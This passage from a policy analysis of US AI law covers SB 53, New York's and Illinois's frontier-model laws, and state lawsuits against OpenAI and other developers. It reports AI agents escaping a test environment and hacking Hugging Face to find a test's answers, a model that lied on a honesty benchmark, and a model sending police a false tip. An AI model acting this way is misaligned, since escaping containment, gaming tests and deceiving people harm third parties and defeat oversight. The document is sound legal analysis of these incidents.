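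The whistleblower rules are stronger, but they protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish these employees for telling the authorities about a violation of the Act or a substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

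Only the attorney general can sue for fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for a company that size would be about €600 million. If skipping some tests saved the company $50 million, a single fine would not deter it, even if the company was certain to be caught. For the fines to exceed the savings, the attorney general would need to prove more than 50 violations, and the Act has no rule for counting them. Bad publicity and the risk of an employee reporting the company are probably larger deterrents than the fine.

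### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite much of it, and signed the final version in March 2026. It now resembles SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

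The gap between the two deadlines may be smaller than it looks, because a short deadline does little if the company controls when it starts to run. Under Hochul's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical incident has occurred. If a developer notices odd behavior on 1 March and decides on 20 March that it was a critical incident, New York's deadline under the memo would be 23 March. California counts from discovery, so its deadline would be 16 March or 4 April, depending on which day counts as the discovery.

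The larger difference is that New York is creating an office to supervise developers, while California has reports sent to an agency that mainly deals with fires and earthquakes. The New York office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can write detailed rules, so the legislature doesn't have to pass a new statute whenever the technology changes. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they must pay a share of the cost of administering the system, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

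Illinois became the third state to act when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which is one of the duties that California dropped. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The duty to have a framework also starts only in 2028, but by then every large developer should have one to comply with California's law.

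These laws can affect developers' conduct beyond the three states, because a developer normally sells the same model throughout the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026), so leaving them to avoid the rules would be expensive. The standard will last only if the federal government keeps failing to override state AI laws.

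### Counting computation or revenue

Some existing models meet California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although Brookings, another Washington think tank, describes it as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, had passed the threshold, and they expected other leading developers to follow soon. OpenAI has since published a framework for frontier models as SB 53 defines them. When critics accused it in February 2026 of breaking the Act with a new model, OpenAI replied that it had complied and did not claim that the model was below the threshold.

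A better criticism is that computation is a poor guide to danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins point to the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which fell below the threshold although US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than American rivals. Better training methods could also let a developer build a more dangerous model with less computation. SB 53 combines computation with revenue, which avoids burdening small firms but opens gaps of its own, as three invented developers show:

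| Developer | Annual revenue | Largest training run | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | $20 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | All of them |
| Start-up living on investors' money | $100 million | 2 × 10²⁶ | Short release reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection and honesty about catastrophic risk; no framework and no fines under the Act |
| Technology giant with an efficient model | $20 billion | 8 × 10²⁵ | None |

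The technology giant is the best argument for covering firms by size instead of models by computation. Much of what a framework deals with, such as security against theft, internal reporting and the use of unreleased models, concerns the whole company, and weak security remains a risk even if the company's latest model needed less computation. Revenue is also easier to check than computation, which outsiders can usually only estimate. Many large companies publish their revenue, and because SB 53 uses the previous year's figure, a developer knows early in the year whether it is above the threshold.

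Revenue measures whether a firm can afford compliance, but the best argument against relying on it is that a well-funded start-up can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. Annual spending on AI development would probably capture such firms better, though accountants could disagree about what to include. A rule based on size alone would also reach a supermarket chain that trains a small chatbot. One sensible combination would require a framework from developers that spend above a set amount, apply it to all their general-purpose models, and keep a computation threshold as a backstop for small firms with very large models.

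New York has moved partly in this direction by amending its definition of "large frontier developer" to use revenue instead of computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify that they are.

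### What five developers published before and after

Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to turn the industry's voluntary commitments into law and put competitors on an equal footing. Consistent with that, the companies that had made those commitments mostly didn't have to change much.

| Developer | Before Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 | Since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 |
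|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (2023, revised April 2025) | Preparedness Framework, plus a separate legal document from May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (2023, revised several times) | A separate legal document, published in December 2025; scaling policy rewritten in February 2026 without the general promise to pause |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024; new versions in February and September 2025) | Version 3.1 of the same framework, April 2026 |
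| Meta | A framework, by March 2025 | Unclear |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, fuller version that August | Unclear |

All five companies had a framework before the law existed, so the duty to publish one changed little for them. SB 53 did not bring in new companies either, since the number of published frameworks stayed at twelve. The uncertainty about Meta and xAI is unfortunate because the Midas Project had judged that both fell short of their Seoul promises, so a binding rule had more to improve at those two companies than at Anthropic.

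Google's revision is the clearest improvement in the table. A researcher at GovAI describes the changes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google added an earlier set of thresholds, so it must assess and reduce some risks while the possible harm is "significant" but not yet "severe". It also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But the new thresholds are vague, and Google involves outsiders only "as needed". The improvement is also weak evidence for SB 53, because Google had already revised its framework twice in 2025 without a law in force, and the EU's rules gave it another reason to revise it.

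The timing of safety reports also improved, but the change began too early to credit to the law alone. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had still not published a model card (a short report on a model's abilities and risks) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that OpenAI had published one for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 thin. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, the day of the model's release and six weeks before SB 53 took effect. Google may have been preparing for the law or responding to a year of criticism.

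Outside grades show no obvious jump since the law took effect either. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the month before, and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) both ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the top three. OpenAI overtook Anthropic on risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of tests. The grades cover much more than SB 53 does. Evidence on the law's confidential duties will take longer, since the state's first anonymised summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027.

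### Why some developers keep two documents

The most visible effect of SB 53 is that Anthropic and OpenAI now each have one document for regulators and another for their voluntary policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a statement of what it thinks best practice should be. Anthropic writes in the current scaling policy that it wants to keep that document focused on the most important measures and will deal with differing legal requirements elsewhere.

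OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves both as the framework SB 53 requires and as the public summary required under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds. This is a fair practical reason for a second document, because a company that thinks a smaller model is dangerous shouldn't have to ignore it to match a statute.

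A less flattering reason is that a company can be fined for breaking a promise in the legal document, so its lawyers will want few specific promises there. OpenAI's legal document does include a firm promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until OpenAI has reduced the risk enough. But OpenAI judges what is acceptable, and the document sorts models into tiers of danger without attaching particular safeguards to each tier. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's legal document, which she calls significantly thinner than the company's scaling policy.

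Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause shows how the split can leave a commitment outside the legal document. When Anthropic published that document, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their transparency practices as competition intensified. Two months later it dropped the promise, which was only in the voluntary policy. Even a promise in the legal document would not have been permanent, since SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it explains why. The explanation is still useful, because Zhu found that companies often leave weakened commitments out of their own accounts of a revision.

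SB 53 still has some bearing on the voluntary documents, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company tells the public that it follows its voluntary policy but knows that it doesn't, the attorney general could argue that it has broken this rule. A company that made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds would have a defence.

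Google has kept a single framework. The GovAI researcher tentatively welcomes this and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to separate theirs. One document is easier for outsiders to follow and makes it harder for a company to advertise strict rules while being legally bound only by loose ones. But if every sentence carries legal risk, Google may eventually make its whole framework more cautious.

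### Two disputes in February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework called for safeguards at this rating against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. It also argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

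Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that kind of independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

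This last criticism is the strongest. OpenAI may well have meant the rule the way it now reads it, but it explained that reading only in the safety report released with the model, when nobody could object in time. It would have been cleaner to amend the framework and publish a justification, as SB 53 allows. Good faith might not protect OpenAI in court, because the Act's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework, though an honest mistake would presumably lower the fine. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public doesn't know whether any official has examined the question.

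Google's dispute began on 12 February, when it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new safety evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". Gallagher asked whether Google had published any. By her account, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Google later added that it had run further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

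A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which would make Google's first answer misleading. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because using more computation to answer can also raise a score substantially. Either way, the performance increase was material in any ordinary sense of the word. If Google did run new tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, but the public can't tell.

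SB 53 doesn't clearly settle such a case. It requires a new report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, but the developer defines in its own framework what counts as substantial. Two months later, version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced "material capability change assessments" to help decide whether a new version of a model has gained meaningful abilities. The dispute was about that same question, although nothing shows that it led to the change.

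### Should a company write its own rules?

The best case for letting developers write the rules is that a binding framework keeps much of the flexibility of a voluntary promise. Google published four versions of its framework in under two years, and no legislature is likely to revise a statute that often. Gallagher, who disagrees, reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing standards, since nobody yet knows which are best.

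Making a company's own rules binding also changes what outsiders can do when the company ignores them. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by saying that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Critics could only complain then, but today California's attorney general could ask a judge to decide whether the limit applied, if the model had used enough computation to count as a frontier model.

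The law makes strict promises riskier than weak ones. A developer that promises ten tests and completes nine has broken the law, while one that promises three and completes them has complied, although it knows much less about its model. Stelling and colleagues gave low scores to the frameworks that companies wrote voluntarily, and the risk of fines now gives companies a reason to promise even less. SB 53 sets no minimum standard to prevent this, so the only deterrent is the criticism a company may face when it publishes the weaker framework.

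The other weakness is that compliance is hard to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both February disputes fit this description, since a nonprofit started them by reading public documents. Illinois's auditors will be able to look inside the companies, though the companies will hire them. If auditors only check whether a developer follows its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily.

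Gallagher therefore wants someone other than the developers to write the standards. Her model is financial auditing, where an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for competing private regulators, licensed by the government. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and the regulators would work out the technical methods. This would keep some of the speed of self-written rules. Developers could still choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to be willing to revoke regulators' licences.

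OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The following month, Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena about the incident and said his department was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Regular audits against an outside standard could have given the state some of the subpoenaed information before the attack.

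## California's lawsuit against OpenAI: answering for harm in court

Developers covered by SB 53 know in advance that they must write safety rules and follow them. Under liability law, a court decides after a harm has occurred who should have prevented it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a San Francisco court to hold OpenAI liable.

The case goes back to July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. Its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the hosting platform Hugging Face. The state says about 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets on the platform and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems.

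The known damage was modest for an attack of this size. The state's argument depends more on the harm a future escape like this one could cause.

### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

The California Department of Justice calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, broke its internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

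The complaint also notes that OpenAI removes or omits some of its usual safeguards during testing. A developer has a reason to do this, because it can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. But removing those safeguards makes containment more important, and OpenAI had assured the public that its test environments were secure and closely watched.

The state calls these assurances misleading. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, but a gap of more than 50 needs explaining. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

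Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

The penalty depends mostly on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts once against each defendant, the total is $400,000. If the court instead counts each of a million misled users once against each defendant, the total is $5 billion. California courts have sometimes found large numbers of violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, under the same law and a related one on false advertising.

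OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that the company says it has published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and created a framework for identifying and disclosing such behavior. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards, including with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. OpenAI says it has cooperated with the attorney general and will continue to.

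OpenAI is right that other companies have similar problems, but that is a weak legal defence. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Hardly any tugs carried them, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. OpenAI's point is better as an argument for rules that cover every developer.

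OpenAI had announced new safeguards by 26 August, almost three months before the state sued, so the lawsuit didn't cause them. Fear of a lawsuit may have contributed, as may embarrassment, customers' worries and the European Commission's questions. The investigation more clearly produced information, because the figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI's answers to the attorney general.

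### Why California used older laws

The complaint's cover page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance section of the Civil Code. Neither the cover page nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. That law could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and a plaintiff can generally prove the first kind by showing a breach of another statute. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies would resemble a claim under SB 53 if those policies were in OpenAI's published framework.

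The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 concerns only catastrophes, and the Hugging Face attack was far from one. SB 53's penalty is a fine, whereas under the older laws a judge can order a company to change what it does. The older laws are also broad. Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) quotes Bonta's office as saying the Unfair Competition Law covers "new, creative, and cutting-edge forms" of misconduct. According to the lawyer's newsletter *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, attorneys general across the country had settled on this approach by February 2025, when their national association identified consumer-protection statutes as a main tool for AI cases.

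The disadvantage is that a developer learns what "unfair" means for a test environment only from a judgment, perhaps years later, and the judge will know that the precautions failed. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

### Negligence, strict liability and public nuisance

California's lawsuit combines consumer protection and public nuisance claims. Someone who has suffered harm would more usually sue for negligence or strict liability, and Hugging Face could try either if it wanted compensation.

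| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | A likely defence | The issue in the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | The precautions were reasonable at the time | Whether OpenAI should have contained its agents better |
| Strict liability | A defective product or an unusually dangerous activity caused the harm, however careful the defendant was | The product had no defect, or the activity was not unusually dangerous | Whether testing hacking agents is more like blasting rock or like ordinary software work |
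| Public nuisance | The defendant substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that the community shares | The harm was private, or the activity's value outweighs it | Whether the tests endangered internet users generally |

The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence and strict liability can lead to different amounts of risky activity. Suppose each test of a hacking model is worth $30,000 to a developer and creates an expected harm of $50,000 to outsiders. Better containment costs $10,000 per test and cuts the expected harm to $25,000. Under Hand's formula, the developer must pay for containment, because it costs less than the $25,000 of expected harm it prevents. A developer that takes this precaution owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it gains $20,000 per test and keeps testing. But each test costs society $35,000 in precautions and expected harm, more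 than the $30,000 it is worth.

Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay the whole $35,000, so it cancels the test. On these figures, that is the better result. But suppose the test also teaches other companies how to defend themselves, and that this is worth another $20,000. The test is then worth $50,000 to society and should go ahead, but the developer will still cancel it unless somebody pays for that benefit. Strict liability is therefore more attractive for commercial activity than for safety research, though a test of a model's hacking abilities may be both.

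Public nuisance traditionally covers things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. It lets a state ask a court to order the defendant to remove a danger that threatens many people, without waiting for each of them to suffer a loss and sue. California argues in its complaint that governments, businesses and ordinary internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. This is close to Calabresi's argument, since one company can probably secure its own test environment more cheaply than everyone else can defend against what gets out. OpenAI can answer that everyone connected to the internet needs defences against hackers anyway, and that the July attack mainly harmed one company.

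Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In California, local governments began a lead-paint case in 2000, and it ended in 2019 when three manufacturers agreed to pay $305 million towards removing the hazard. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. The California precedent helps Bonta, but it also shows that a contested nuisance case can take almost two decades. That is too long to wait for a rule about AI models, which developers replace every few months.

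### When the deployer misuses the tool

Software companies and their trade groups object that strict liability for developers ignores what deployers do with a tool. Suppose two hospitals buy the same model to summarise patients' notes. One has a doctor check every summary, while the other copies the summaries straight into prescriptions. If the developer must pay for every injury the summaries cause, it will raise its price for both hospitals, so the careful one subsidises the careless one. The careless hospital also has less reason to check the summaries.

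This is a good argument against making developers pay for everything, but strict liability is narrower than that. The injured patient usually has to prove that the product was defective, and courts can reduce or refuse compensation when somebody used it in an unforeseeable way. The developer can also require customers by contract to check the output. An EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 takes roughly this approach. It treats software as a product, so an injured person must prove a defect but not that the manufacturer was careless.

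The objection does not apply to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI built the models and ran them itself, so no customer could have caused or prevented the escape.

### Harm larger than the company

Liability also works poorly when a company could do more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is

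0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

Now suppose that the developer could remove the risk by spending $200 million a year. Society would gain $800 million a year from this. But if the developer is worth $50 billion, that is the most a court can take from it, so its own expected loss is only

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year.

It would be spending $200 million to save $50 million, so liability alone will not persuade it to. Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. In general, a developer that thinks only about liability will remove a risk if

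B < P × (the smaller of L and W)

where W is what the company is worth and the other letters mean the same as in Hand's formula. In this example the developer would have to be worth more than $200 billion. Some developers probably are, judging by the size of Anthropic's share sale. But a company's shares would collapse after a disaster that its model had caused, so much of that value would be gone before victims could collect it.

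Negligence can give a developer a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose a different precaution costs $40 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it saves the $50 billion developer only $25 million, because the developer still pays if the disaster happens anyway. Under negligence, it removes the developer's entire $50 million expected loss, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. The developer would buy the precaution only under negligence. But the negligence rule works only if courts can tell what reasonable care was, which is hard for a new technology.

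Compulsory insurance is one proposed remedy. If the developer had to insure the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year, so it would spend $200 million on prevention to avoid paying that. Insurers could also inspect its precautions, as they do at factories. But insurers are unlikely to offer that much coverage. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's share-sale documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. With $100 billion of insurance on top of its own $50 billion, the developer would save only $150 million a year through prevention, which is still less than the $200 million cost.

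One large insurance scheme is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires US nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, a tiny fraction of the loss in the example. The Act also caps the operators' liability, which critics call a subsidy because the public bears the rest of the risk. Insurers of AI would also have to set prices with no record of past catastrophes.

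In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested using punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a small harm that could have been much worse, these damages would make the developer pay for the larger risk it took. In the example, the developer ignores $950 million of expected harm a year. If the same carelessness also has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing a minor incident, a punitive award of $9.5 billion per incident, which a $50 billion company could pay, would cover the ignored harm on average (0.1 × $9.5 billion = $950 million a year).

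Critics reply that a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about that chance. US law also restricts punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the minor incident did $10 million of damage, the award might be limited to about $90 million, which adds only $9 million a year to the developer's expected costs. California also normally requires proof of malice, oppression or fraud, and Weil's proposal would need courts or legislators to relax such requirements.

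Neither remedy closes the gap for the largest risks. A regulator can avoid this problem by ordering the developer to spend the $200 million, because the order applies before any harm and doesn't depend on what the developer could pay afterwards, but the regulator must know which precaution to order.

### Florida and the families

Liability is better suited to harms that a company can pay for, such as those alleged in chatbot lawsuits. Several claim that ChatGPT contributed to users' delusions, suicides or violent crimes. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The following month, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman and by the company's actions after a suit over a teenager's suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

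OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of that September. In November 2025, Character.AI, a chatbot company that several families had sued, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Both changes addressed the dangers the families had described, and they came much faster than a judgment would have. They are better evidence that liability changes conduct than anything in the Hugging Face case so far. The effect of the lawsuits is still hard to separate from other pressure, since federal regulators had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and California was passing a law on companion chatbots.

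On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in what the state calls the first such case by any US state. The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental-control page, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Bringing several claims is sensible because nobody knows which theory a court will accept for a chatbot. Florida is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure.

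Florida's suit treats ChatGPT as a defective product and cites a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Causation will probably be harder to prove than in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's agents carried out the hacking, because a person chose to carry out the shooting. Florida would have to show that such a crime was foreseeable and that ChatGPT contributed to it.

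Florida is suing Altman personally, which fits Thompson's point that an organisation's responsibility shouldn't hide the individuals who made the decisions. Florida law allows such suits against officers who directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices. No executive could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, but personal liability may still make executives more careful, because shareholders would otherwise bear most of the loss. It could also encourage executives to avoid learning about dangers, unless courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

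When California sued OpenAI in November, at least eight other states already had cases against the company over chatbot harms, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded to those cases by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

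Four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a San Francisco court. The four nonprofits asked the court to halt further development of frontier models, a much larger demand than California's. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies themselves. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", and cites Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also describes incidents involving companies other than OpenAI, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The executives' statements make it hard for the companies to call a catastrophe unforeseeable, but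 they are weaker evidence that one is likely or that a particular business practice is illegal today. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence that AI systems get around safety controls credible but the claims about human extinction speculative.

The nonprofits must also meet a requirement that does not apply to Bonta. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. But the four groups must still connect their own costs to the companies' conduct, and a risk to the public is not by itself a financial loss to them.

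An order against all five companies, like a law, would avoid the antitrust problem and part of the competition problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. But the order would not cover Chinese developers or other US firms, so it would solve much less than the two-developer game suggests.

The nonprofits' request also raises the question of whether a court has the democratic authority to grant it. Deciding whether OpenAI misled people about its test environment is ordinary work for a judge, but to halt frontier development, a judge would have to weigh future medicines, jobs and national security against a disputed risk of disaster. California courts can decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. They may be especially reluctant here because Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a much narrower ban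 on releasing some models, only two years earlier.

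## New York City's hiring law and Colorado's AI Act: duties on those who use AI

The halt to frontier development that the four nonprofits want would do little for people whom existing programs turn down for jobs. New York City and Colorado have tried to protect such people by placing duties on the organisations that use AI. New York City began enforcing its law in 2023, with disappointing results. Colorado passed a much broader act in 2024 but replaced it in 2026, before it took effect.

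### The case for duties on deployers

A deployer decides what a system is used for. An employer, for example, can use the same language model to write a job advertisement or to rank the people who answer it. The employer also knows what the job involves. It deals with applicants directly, so it can tell them that it uses software, listen to complaints and change decisions. Where a flaw matters only in certain uses, deployers can often prevent the harm most easily. The EU relies on similar reasoning when it requires banks to have staff oversee credit-scoring tools.

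Epic, a US company that makes software for patient records, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) reports that the tool did well in the company's own tests but far worse in hospitals, where it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The failure became visible only in use, which is a good reason to make hospitals monitor such tools. But one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected. Epic could fix that design error for every hospital at once.

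Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue more generally for many kinds of defence against AI's risks. Alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals people intend, is only one of these, and they think society's resilience needs to become central. They favour this approach because, although they consider advanced AI transformative, they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society more than the speed of progress in the models does.

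If they are right, what hospitals and employers do with a model deserves at least as much attention as the model itself, and there may be time for rules on its use to work. However, none of their four theses assigns a legal duty to anyone. They want serious reform of institutions, which could mean duties on deployers, better-staffed regulators or public money for hospitals' computer security. Slow organisations are a reason to help deployers adapt, and a law that penalises deployers is only one way to do that.

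### How New York City's law works

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rules interpret the quoted phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

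An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex and race every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants in the city that it will use the tool and what qualifications the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so at the top rate a single violation lasting a year would cost $547,500. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. Applicants can complain to the city but can't sue under the law.

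All of these duties fall on employers and employment agencies, although most employers lease their tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. The city therefore placed the duties on employers partly because of the limits of its legal power.

### Working out an impact ratio

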